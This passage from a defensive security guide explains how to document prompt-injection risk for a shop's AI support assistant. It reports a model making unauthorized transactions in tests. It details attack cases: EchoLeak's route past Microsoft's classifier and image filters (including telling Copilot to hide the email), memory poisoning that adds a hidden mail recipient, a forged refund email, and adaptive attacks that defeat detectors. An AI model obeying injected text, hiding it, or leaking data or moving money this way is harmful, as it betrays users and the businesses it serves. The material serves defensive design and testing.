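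Many of the newest models resisted the attacks, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 did not. The difference seems to be real, since the agent obtained only one more code in about 2,700 conversations in a later stage focused on the remaining models. But the researchers used one attacking agent, did not repeat attempts systematically, and do not claim that the 50 are secure. The exact-match rule may also have missed codes that a model leaked partially or in disguised form.

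A success in the audit shows that, at least once, the model followed a user's request over an explicit instruction from the developer. The same failure could affect an instruction to refund only damaged goods, although the audit didn't measure that. It also doesn't show how readily a model would reveal a customer's address or misuse a tool. The code was meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal something that looked like a password.

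Results also don't carry over from one path to another. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed its code in the audit. Fernando Irarrázaval used the same model in an OpenClaw assistant and invited the public to extract a secret from it by email. Willison reports that all 6,000 attempts failed. The two tests had different instructions, secret locations and attackers, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered. A shop that cited only the email result would have no evidence about its chat window.

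Zoppi Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP's advice that the prompt "should not be considered a secret, nor should it be used as a security ...". The shop's prompt contains its refund policy and descriptions of three tools, and the shop loses little if customers read them. If the prompt also contained a password for the payment service or a staff discount code, a customer would gain the means to exceed his rights just by reading it, and the worst outcome in the first row would have to include that.

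### EchoLeak from the email to the leak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is an indirect injection whose full attack path has been published. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the company and can't open Copilot, but can email an employee.

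Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that Aim got past it with an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Aim also made the email cover many common office topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions.

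Later, the employee asks Copilot about her work. Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents and combines them into one input. The model follows the stranger's instructions, picks the most sensitive information it can find and writes it into the address of an image in its answer.

Two more safeguards should have stopped the leak. Copilot removed outside links and images from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. When the browser requested the image, the Teams service passed the request on to the attacker's server, which received the data. The employee might have noticed a broken image, but she would have had no reason to connect it with the email, because the attacker had also instructed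 Copilot not to mention the email.

According to Ravia, EchoLeak could expose anything in the model's input, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files, and no customer setting would have prevented it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. The attack had been demonstrated, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

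"Zero-click" means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, though she still has to ask Copilot a question. Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Willison lists similar data-stealing attacks on more than a dozen products, going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. EchoLeak was new in that the victim didn't have to point the assistant at a hostile page or click on a link.

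Official severity scores for the same attack path can differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A sentence such as "a stranger's email can send out the most sensitive document Copilot has retrieved" is more useful to the person accepting the risk than either number.

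A path table for Copilot would have shown the danger even if nobody knew the specific attack techniques. The email row would have listed "anyone" under writers, and "read internal files" and "display images" under powers. Each of the three safeguards on that path had a gap, but the row would have been the same if all three had worked.

Where data leaves a system also affects who can notice the leak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, in which an email with hidden text made ChatGPT's research agent search a user's Gmail account and visit a URL containing the results. The request came from the agent's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed this in August 2025, again with no known victims.

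### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning lasts longer than an attack like EchoLeak, in which the email has to be retrieved again for every leak. Many assistants store facts and preferences for later conversations, and an attacker who gets a false entry into that store can influence the assistant long after the original text is gone.

Companies already attempt this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts intended to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The companies usually placed the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Clicking the button opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

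Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed a memory. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviors reported earlier. The companies were ordinary businesses, but criminals could use the same buttons.

These buttons also make direct and indirect injection harder to tell apart, because the assistant receives the text as the user's own message, although a stranger wrote it and the user may never have read it. If a link could open the shop's chat window with a question filled in, the author would have to expand the description of who can write a chat message from "anyone who opens the shop's website" to include anyone who can get a customer to click a link.

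*ZoneClaw* (2026) traces how a false memory planted by an email later causes an agent to leak a message. A user asks the agent to read the unread email and record anything new in its memory file. One email contains an invented rule that all outgoing mail must be copied to an outside address for audit purposes. The agent stores the rule alongside three genuine facts. In a later session, the user asks the agent to send a message to Sarah, and it adds the attacker's address as a hidden recipient. The user's request named Sarah but didn't rule out other recipients, so the agent applied the stored rule.

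The researchers repeated the test with a defense that inspects each new memory. It let the false rule through because an audit requirement seemed a plausible justification. This is one worked example from a paper that proposes a competing defense, so it doesn't show how often such inspection fails.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests emails that try to plant false facts without the user noticing, for example that the user's daily limit for money transfers has gone up to $10,000. Such a false memory couldn't raise the shop's $50 limit, because the refund code doesn't read the model's memory. It could still lead the model to treat undamaged lamps as refundable under the shop's current policy.

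The shop's old tickets act as memory for its assistant, even though the shop never added a memory feature. Anyone can add to them by sending an email, and the code retrieves them weeks later without checking whether they are true. Faizan gives the example of a travel assistant that reads a hidden passage on a web page and recommends a fake booking service a month later. His demonstration is a short script with no language model, so it illustrates the delay but can't show how often a real model would act on the passage.

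The delay affects how the shop cleans up after an incident. If the shop deletes the lamp email from the inbox, the ticket, any summary of it and any reply that quoted it remain. The row for past tickets should therefore record where copies of the text are stored and how long the shop keeps them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short checks can show, before every path is traced, whether an assistant has a dangerous combination of powers. One is for what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from a system that has all three, and that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding the combination. His example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector had all three powers by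 itself because it could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish changes.

The support assistant also has all three. It can look up customers' orders, it reads email from strangers, and it sends replies. Its chat window displays links and images, which can carry data out too.

Suppose the shop responds by removing every way for data to leave. Staff now answer all messages themselves, and the assistant only reads email and issues refunds. The trifecta is no longer complete, so an attacker can't use the assistant to obtain another customer's address. The lamp email still works, because the shop's own payment system sends $48 to the attacker's bank account and the attack doesn't require sending data out.

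Willison presents the trifecta as a way to recognize data theft, so this isn't a mistake in his argument. But a reviewer who used it as the only check would approve an assistant that strangers can instruct to pay them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers this case. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

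- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or an account balance. A refund does this, so the cut-down assistant still has C even though it can no longer message anyone.

The assistant has B even though it needs only an order number to pay a refund and sees no private data, because B also includes sensitive systems and a payment system is surely one. If it had only A and C, it would pass. Meta allows that combination because an injection would then have no meaningful impact, which isn't true of an assistant that pays out money.

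An agent may have all three properties if a person approves its actions or if there is "another reliable means of validation". Refunds above $50 meet this condition, at least on paper, because they go to staff. Smaller refunds don't, because the $50 limit validates only the amount, not whether the customer is owed a refund. The shop could validate that by checking in the returns system that the lamp has come back.

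Human approval can fail too, and Meta warns that people may confirm a request without reading it. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid developers by replacing one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic ran the test to compare people with its own automatic checker, and approving commands all day is different from approving an occasional refund. Still, the shop shouldn't document staff approval as if it always blocked the attack.

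The words "in a session" cause another problem for the shop. Meta treats a session with a fresh input as a new start, so an agent could read untrusted text in one session and use sensitive tools in the next, but this works only if none of that text carries over. The support assistant loads old tickets at the start of every session, so it has property A before the new customer writes anything.

An assistant that passes both checks can still do some harm. Meta says its rule doesn't cover less serious results, such as misinformation in an answer. If the shop removed the refund tool and every outside channel except plain text in the chat, a poisoned ticket could still lead the assistant to give a customer a fraudster's phone number, so the path would stay in the table with a different worst outcome.

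The shop should record that all four paths in the current assistant combine A, B and C, and that unattended refunds of up to $50 are an exception to the Rule of Two. The head of operations can then accept or refuse that specific exception.

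## Recording what each control does and where it fails

The path table shows what an outsider could achieve if the model did whatever he wanted. Controls are the safeguards on those paths. Maintainers look them up before changing the code, and reviewers check that they work as described. Each control's entry needs six fields: the paths it covers, how it works, where the code enforces it, what it assumes, how it fails, and which test exercises it. The shop's entry for its refund limit could look like this:

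| Field | Refund limit |
|---|---|
| Paths covered | All four, where the outcome is a refund. It does nothing about leaked order data or misleading replies. |
| How it works | The code pays refunds of up to $50 and holds larger ones for staff approval. |
| Where enforced | In the refund function, immediately before the call to the payment provider |
| Assumptions | The amount the code checks is the amount the provider pays. No other tool can move money. |
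| How it fails | It doesn't check whether the shop owes the refund, so the $48 lamp refund goes through. It checks each payment separately, so an attacker can request several. |
| Test | A mock test in which a scripted model requests $500, with the date and version of the last run |

The "where enforced" field affects how far a reader can trust the other fields. In the refund function, the $50 rule is a deterministic control, a safeguard in ordinary code that works the same way whatever the model outputs. If the rule were only a sentence in the model's instructions, it would be a probabilistic control, which makes a successful injection less likely but still possible.

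Deterministic controls also have gaps, as the lamp refund shows, but a reviewer can find them by reading the code. A probabilistic control can fail at its intended task, and the reviewer can't tell from the code when it will.

### Marking outside text

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell that text apart from its instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding converts the text into a scheme such as base64, which capable models can decode. In each version, the developer's instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

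Hines and colleagues tested delimiters, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 documents containing variations of a simple attack that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Delimiters only halved the rate, and an attacker who learns the symbol can include it in the injected text. The researchers advise against delimiters because the more effective methods are also easy to add. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4's performance suffered much less.

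Those models are now very old. Hines and colleagues designed the marks to show the model where text came from, but later work casts doubt on whether that is why the method helped. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports on a version that inserted a marker into emails every eight characters. It worked mainly by breaking the injected phrases into unfamiliar tokens, so it would probably work poorly against attacks in some languages. If the shop has tested its spotlighting only on English email, that belongs under assumptions.

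The entry should also list the texts that the code marks. If the code marks new emails but not old tickets, the lamp email will be unmarked the next time the assistant retrieves the customer's history.

### Hardening the prompt

Prompt hardening means adding rules about what the model must refuse to the developer's instructions. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) tested it on TicketOracle, a mock concert-ticket site they built with deliberate weaknesses. The site's assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. Outsiders couldn't reach the site's administration pages, but the assistant could because it ran on the same server.

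The researchers ran five attack scenarios in April 2026. In four of them, the attacker typed into the chat and tried to make the assistant probe internal services, reveal user records, change data, or change data without any visible response. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent customer later asked about that concert. The researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models.

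Without hardening, typed attacks succeeded against five of the seven models, all except GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Hardening the instructions with an allow-list of addresses and concerts (a list of permitted values, with everything else refused) stopped every typed attack. The planted review still worked on Llama 3.3 70B in all ten trials, compared with six before hardening. On GPT-oss 120B, its successes fell from five to none. The other five models resisted it with and without hardening.

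A change in the planted review may explain the increase for Llama. When the researchers tested the hardened version, they added a false notice to the review that the allow-list had grown, so the increase doesn't establish that hardening made Llama weaker. The ten trials also took place in a single conversation, so one answer could influence the next. The result for typed attacks is limited too, because the researchers did not optimize the attacks' wording against the models.

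In these results, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant fetched the forbidden address and repeated the result in its reply, except in the scenario without a visible response. An assistant that deleted a user without mentioning it in its reply would have counted as resisting. The shop should instead count a refund as a success for the attacker as soon as the money moves.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the allow-list catches bad addresses "before the model's reasoning can act on them", but the list was only text in the model's instructions. If the fetching tool had checked the same list in code, the planted review could not have led any of the models to obtain the administration page. A maintainer could not tell from a control entry that reads only "allow-list" whether the shop enforces the list in code or only states it in the model's instructions.

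### Detectors and adversarial training

An injection detector is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each incoming text, and the application's code blocks anything above a threshold or diverts it to a queue. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also holds up more genuine email. A customer's email saying "please ignore my previous message, I found the receipt" could easily end up in the queue.

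Detection might miss the lamp email because its forged note reads like the approvals that staff write every day and doesn't need to contain a command. Simple phrase filters are even weaker because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword an attack.

Adversarial training trains the main model on attack examples so that it learns to continue with its original task. A company that buys access to a model can't do this itself, but the vendor may have. In that case, the "where enforced" entry should give the exact model version, because the control can change when the vendor replaces the model, even if the company's own code stays the same.

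### What happens when the attacker adapts

Researchers often test these controls with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as managing email and booking travel while some of the data it reads contains injections. The benchmark comes with a fixed set of attacks, so a low attack success rate shows how a control handles attacks that weren't designed to beat it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses against adaptive attackers. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defenses, which included spotlighting, detectors and adversarially trained models. A few of the 12 targeted jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

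For the AgentDojo tests, one model proposed an attack, the researchers ran the defended agent on it, and another model scored how close the attack came to succeeding. The first model then revised the more promising attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The results for an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro include the following:

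| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The adaptive column gives the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working attack, so 99% doesn't mean that 99 out of 100 emails would succeed. When the search succeeded, it typically took only 13 tries against the undefended agent, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The best detector in the table also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half, which would leave the shop's customers waiting for staff.

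Training on known attacks didn't protect the model either. MetaSecAlign, an adversarially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search achieved 96%. In the contest, people found a working attack in every scenario.

The defenses did better on GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defense, and spotlighting reduced the adaptive search's success from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close that gap, but they didn't show it.

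Their attackers also had an advantage that the lamp customer lacks, because their search had access to the agent's responses and, for detectors, the confidence score. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that advantage. Its automated attacker wasn't told which defense was in place, only whether an injection had worked, which is about what a customer could learn from his bank statement. On an agent using GPT-4o mini, PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive ones succeeded 28% of the time.

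If one detector misses 10% of attacks, adding another with the same miss rate is unlikely to cut the misses to 1%, because an attacker who can retry will look for wording that gets past both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks continued to work against several detectors combined. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and the shop can fairly describe its own that way.

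A figure from a paper or vendor should therefore go into the entry with its test conditions. *PromptArmor* (2025), for example, reports a 0.00% attack success rate for its detector. The shop could write "0.00% on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1; not tested on our email" rather than "blocks all known attacks", which would be a much larger claim.

### The entry for the email detector

Suppose the shop's first draft reads: "Prompt injection by email: mitigated (detector installed)." Security specialists use "mitigated" for any reduction in risk, so the author could defend the sentence. But the head of operations may take it to mean that the lamp refund can no longer happen. A maintainer may see no harm in raising the refund limit, and a reviewer may skip the email path. The full entry makes those mistakes harder:

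| Field | Email detector |
|---|---|
| Paths covered | New emails only. It does not scan chat messages, attachments, order notes, or tickets from before the shop installed it. |
| How it works | A classifier scores the plain text of each email. The code sends high-scoring emails to staff and the rest to the assistant. |
| Where enforced | In the code that imports email, after conversion to plain text |
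| Assumptions | An attack will resemble the examples used to train the classifier. The vendor has not changed the classifier since the last test. |
| How it fails | It can miss text that reads like ordinary business, such as a forged staff note. An attacker can reword his email and try again. If the classifier doesn't respond within five seconds, the code lets the email through. It also delays some genuine emails. |
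| Test | The vendor's test on fixed attacks. Nobody has tested it on the shop's own email. |

Somebody probably added the five-second rule so that an outage wouldn't stop customer service, but it leaves the shop with no detector during an outage. A single word in the documentation can hide that gap. Sending unscanned email to staff would be safer, and the head of operations can weigh that against the extra work.

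"Running; reduces the chance of an injection by an unknown amount" would be a more accurate status than "mitigated" because it states what the shop knows. It may look like an admission of failure beside more reassuring entries in the table.

Together, the two entries also show that nothing on that path reliably stops a $48 refund, because the detector may miss the lamp email and the refund limit allows any payment up to $50.

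### Reducing the model's rights

David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep hostile text away from the model. Adaptive tests by Ma and colleagues support this advice. Their attacker got past four of five defenses that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o mini. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls.

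One such safeguard is the rule that ties the model's rights to those of the text's writer. When the input contains text from several people, the least trusted of them sets the limit. In code, this takes four steps:

1. Label each text in the input with its writer: developer, staff member, logged-in customer or unknown person.
2. Find the least trusted writer.
3. Offer the model only the tools and records that this writer could use himself.
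4. Repeat the check whenever a tool returns new text.

Anyone can forge a sender's address, so the application can't tell who wrote an incoming email. The code therefore withholds the refund tool, and the lamp email can at most produce a reply. The entry should mention the drawback that customers whose lamps really did break have to wait for staff or log in to the chat.

The fourth step is easy to forget. The model may start with only a logged-in customer's question and then look up an order whose notes contain somebody else's words. The rule also depends on correct labels. If an employee types a caller's explanation into the order notes, the code will label it as staff text and leave the model with too many rights.

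### Checking the details of each request

An argument is a value that the model supplies when it requests a tool, such as an order number or a refund amount. The application's code can check each argument before anything happens. For a refund, it could require that:

- the order belongs to the logged-in customer;
- the amount, together with earlier refunds, doesn't exceed the price paid;
- the returns system shows that the item has come back, or a member of staff has recorded damage.

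The last check would stop the lamp refund in every channel because the code uses the shop's own records, not the model's output, to determine whether the lamp was returned. The second check prevents an attacker from claiming a refund for the same order twice, which the refund limit alone allows.

The order lookup needs a similar check. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a public case in which a customer-service chatbot accepted any order number and returned other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The chatbot's code never checked who was asking, and the order numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an attacker could work through them. In the shop's assistant, the code should take the customer's identity from the login session so that the model cannot supply a different one.

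An allow-list for the reply tool could permit only the address on the ticket. This prevents a poisoned ticket from making the assistant send a customer's details to an unrelated address. It doesn't help when the attacker sent the email, since his own address is on the list. In that case the shop has to rely on the lookup check, which keeps other people's data out of the model's input. Neither check covers the wording of a reply, so the assistant could still promise a refund that the code would block.

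### Network limits

Network limits restrict which machines the assistant's server can contact. The safest arrangement blocks every outgoing connection except those to services the assistant needs, such as the order database, the mail server and the payment provider. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking connections to internal administration services in particular, which would have stopped the TicketOracle attacks even after the model had followed the injected instructions.

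These limits don't cover images in the shop's chat window, because the customer's browser fetches them over the customer's own connection. The web page needs its own control, and the simplest is to display answers as plain text. EchoLeak showed that an approved address can forward data to one that isn't approved, so the entry should list the approved addresses and note any that forward requests.

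### Human approval

The code that holds a $51 refund until somebody clicks "approve" is deterministic, but the person's decision isn't. The entry should describe both, because a mock test can show that the code holds the refund but not that anyone reads the request before approving it.

Human approval becomes a weaker control as it becomes a habit. Suppose an employee handles 60 refund requests a day and one in a thousand is fraudulent. Approving requests without reading them saves time, and the rare fraudulent one looks like any other, so the employee almost never sees a bad result. After a few weeks, the employee routinely approves requests without reading them.

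Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that people annoyed by approval requests stop reading the information in them. They base this on earlier research on fatigue and app notifications and did not measure it themselves. Anthropic's test, in which few developers refused a dangerous command, is consistent with their warning.

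Even a careful employee can approve the lamp refund if the approval screen shows only the model's summary, because the attacker can influence what the summary says. It might, for example, include a false claim that staff have already agreed to the refund. The screen should take the order, the return status and earlier refunds directly from the shop's records, and show the customer's message with any hidden text made visible.

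The shop can also have its code reject refunds that fail the checks above, so that staff see only cases that need judgment. The entry should record how many requests each person handles and how many they refuse. If staff have refused nothing in six months, there may have been no attacks, or they may be approving requests without reading them.

### Six design patterns

The controls so far can be added to an existing assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose arranging the whole application so that, once the model has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns:

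| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | It can choose the wrong action, and requests that nobody foresaw fail. |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text. | Outside text can still change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email. |
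| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another step combines the answers. | A hostile document can falsify the answer about itself. |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees outside text. A second model reads that text but has no tools, and ordinary code passes its results along as placeholders. | The second model's results can be false or contain the attacker's words. |
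| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends outside text to models without tools. | Outside text can still alter the data that passes through the program. |
| Context minimization | The code removes the user's message before the model writes its final answer. | The message can still influence the earlier steps, such as a database search. |

One of their case studies, a customer-service chatbot for a furniture retailer, closely resembles the shop's assistant. They suggest the action-selector and context minimization for this chatbot, but they assume the text it retrieves is internal and therefore low-risk. The shop's assistant retrieves old tickets that customers wrote, so a shop that copied the design without checking this assumption would leave the ticket path open to injection.

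For email, the shop could borrow from the map-reduce pattern. A model without tools reads each message and returns only an order number and one of five categories, such as "delivery question" or "damaged item". Ordinary code checks the format and acts on the category. For a damaged item, it sends a return label and waits for the parcel. The model can't pass on the forged staff note in the lamp email, because "approved by staff" isn't one of the categories. At worst, the customer receives a return label he shouldn't have.

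This control makes the application less flexible. A customer who wants to keep a scratched lamp at half price doesn't fit any category and has to wait for a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately accept this kind of trade-off because they think an agent that can do anything is unlikely to be reliably safe with current models.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts the code-then-execute pattern into practice. Suppose an employee asks it to email a customer the delivery date in the courier's latest message:

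1. A planning model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches the courier's message, finds the date and emails it to the address on the order.
2. The system runs the program and fetches the message, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the date as a structured value.
4. The system keeps a record of where each value came from and how the program may use it. *ToolFence* (2026) describes how this record follows values through intermediate steps and tool calls, so that untrusted content can't slip into a sensitive action unnoticed.

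If the courier's message includes an instruction to issue a refund, nothing happens, because the program has no refund step. The message can still supply a false delivery date, which the customer will receive. CaMeL also offers no protection if the employee pastes an attacker's text into the original request.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. Nasr and colleagues say that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and "noticeably reduce the utility". One reason is that the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks didn't specify the format of the results. An ordinary agent can look at a result and adjust, but CaMeL's planner can't, and it completed a reasonable share of tasks only after the researchers added the formats. They consider this a small job that a developer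 does once for each set of tools. *ToolFence* found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defenses.

Before adopting CaMeL, the shop could run a month of past tickets through both designs and count how many each handles correctly without staff. That count belongs in the control's entry because a benchmark's task-completion figure wouldn't measure how many of the shop's customers would have to wait.

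Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses but left out CaMeL because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the plan doesn't depend on outside text. That resistance is a strength, but the study didn't test CaMeL on tasks where the next step properly depends on outside text.

Much of the shop's work is like this. When a customer emails the shop, the email is both the untrusted text and the request, and no employee has given instructions that the planner could use instead. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and left the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contained. "Deal with this email" is such a request. They also note that defenses like CaMeL need a clear statement of what the agent should do.

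The shop could provide one by writing a fixed instruction for each category of email. But its developers would then have done most of the planning themselves, and the simpler design with five categories would protect refunds just as well. CaMeL would make more sense for a second assistant used by the shop's own staff, who are trusted and ask for many different things.

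## Stating the residual risk

A risk entry records what an attacker can still do with every control running, what harm could result, and who has agreed to bear it. The head of operations must use this entry to decide whether to accept the risk.

Suppose the assistant runs on Claude Opus 5 and has the refund limit and the email detector. The shop plans to check each refund against its returns records but hasn't built that check yet. In the meantime, it caps the total refunds paid without staff approval at $500 a day. Once a refund would take the day's total above the cap, the refund code sends that request and all later ones to staff until midnight.

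### A vague entry and a usable one

The shop's first draft reads: "Prompt injection may cause unauthorized refunds. Likelihood: low. Impact: medium. Residual risk accepted." Nothing in it is false, but it is of little use to the head of operations. "Medium" could mean $50 or $50,000, and "low" could be based on a test or a hunch. Nobody can tell who accepted the risk or whether that person would still accept it.

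The draft also omits that the loss would probably come from repeated small requests. A request for $500 would go to staff, so an attacker who has found wording that works will request $50 repeatedly instead.

| Field | Repeated small refunds |
|---|---|
| Path | A chat message, email, old ticket or order note leads the model to call the refund tool. |
| What can still happen | An attacker collects many refunds of up to $50, each below the approval limit. The code doesn't check whether the shop owes them. |
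| Worst loss after controls | $500 a day. Staff compare refunds with returns every Monday, so an attacker could take $3,500 before anyone notices. |
| Likelihood and evidence | Somebody will probably try within a year (the author's judgment). Nobody knows how often an attempt would succeed, because nobody has tested the refund tool with the real model. The vendor reports 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, on other applications' tasks. |
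| Accepted by | Head of operations, 7 October 2026 |
| Accepted until | 31 January 2027 |
| Reopen if | Anyone changes the refund limit, the cap, the Monday check or the model; the assistant gains a tool or a new source of text; unattended refunds reach the cap on any day. |

This entry takes longer to write, mostly because the author has to find out facts such as how often staff check refunds. It covers all four paths because they all end at the same refund tool and share the same cap. Leaked order data needs a separate entry because a dollar cap doesn't limit it. The worst-case leak depends on how many customers' orders the lookup will return in one conversation. If the lookup accepts any order number, the leak could include every customer's orders.

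### Working out the worst loss

The shop can calculate the worst loss from its own code and working habits, without knowing how the model behaves. Ten refunds of $50 use up the daily cap. Without the cap, an attacker with a script could obtain 200 refunds overnight, each within the $50 limit, for a total of $10,000.

The $3,500 is the daily cap multiplied by the seven days between checks. If staff compared refunds with returns every morning, the figure would fall to about $500 with no change to the software. The head of operations may well prefer daily checks to accepting the larger loss, but is unlikely to think of them after reading only "Impact: medium".

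The $500 daily cap doesn't limit losses to $500 in any 24 hours, because it resets at midnight and an attacker can take $500 just before and $500 just after. A cap for each customer wouldn't limit the total, since one person can open many accounts. An attacker who uses up the cap by nine in the morning also leaves honest customers waiting for staff for the rest of the day, which belongs in the entry if the shop cares about it.

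OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a real case of an attacker causing losses within a system's limits. GPT‑Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

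Fifty cents was the lowest price the system allowed, so the price limit apparently held. It just didn't limit the loss on each item.

The cap also covers refunds the model issues by mistake, with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of a set of workplace tests, even with a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI made those tasks confusing on purpose, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

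### What the published success rates count

The likelihood of a loss depends on how likely someone is to attempt an attack and how likely the attack is to succeed. Model developers publish only attack success rates, and they count successes in different ways.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It reports direct and indirect injection separately. GPT-Red writes the attacks, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol scored 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones.

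OpenAI reports how often Astra resisted attacks, so the attack success rate is 100% minus that figure. Anthropic's main figures for Opus 5 come from the Gray Swan benchmark and exclude direct injection. They give the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a stated number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

| Test | What the figure counts | Safeguards around the model | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
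| OpenAI, direct | Successful attempts by GPT-Red | Not stated | Sol 0.05%, Astra 0.01% |
| OpenAI, indirect | Successful attempts by GPT-Red | Not stated | Sol 3.77%, Astra 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, as Anthropic reports it | At least one success within 15 attempts, using 1,130 attacks | None added for Claude; uncertain for other companies' models | Opus 5 2.0%, Sol 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, as OpenAI reports it | At least one success within 15 attempts, using 1,810 attacks | On for Astra | Astra 8.5%, Sol 27.0% |
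| Anthropic, coding agents | Successful attempts by an attacking tool tuned on the same scenarios | None, then with Anthropic's injection probes | Opus 5 0.56%, then 0.18% |

Astra's 0.21% and the 0.2% that Opus 5 scored for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark are close only by coincidence, because they come from different attackers and different tasks.

Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest to a common measure. It builds on a public competition run by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. On it, Opus 5 did better than Astra, at 2.0% against 8.5%. But the two companies used different sets of attacks. Sol's result went from 20.0% on the smaller set to 27.0% on the larger one, and Opus 5 might also have done worse on the larger set. The gap is big enough that Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better, but the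 results don't justify writing "four times safer" in a security section.

### Why the rates don't transfer to the shop

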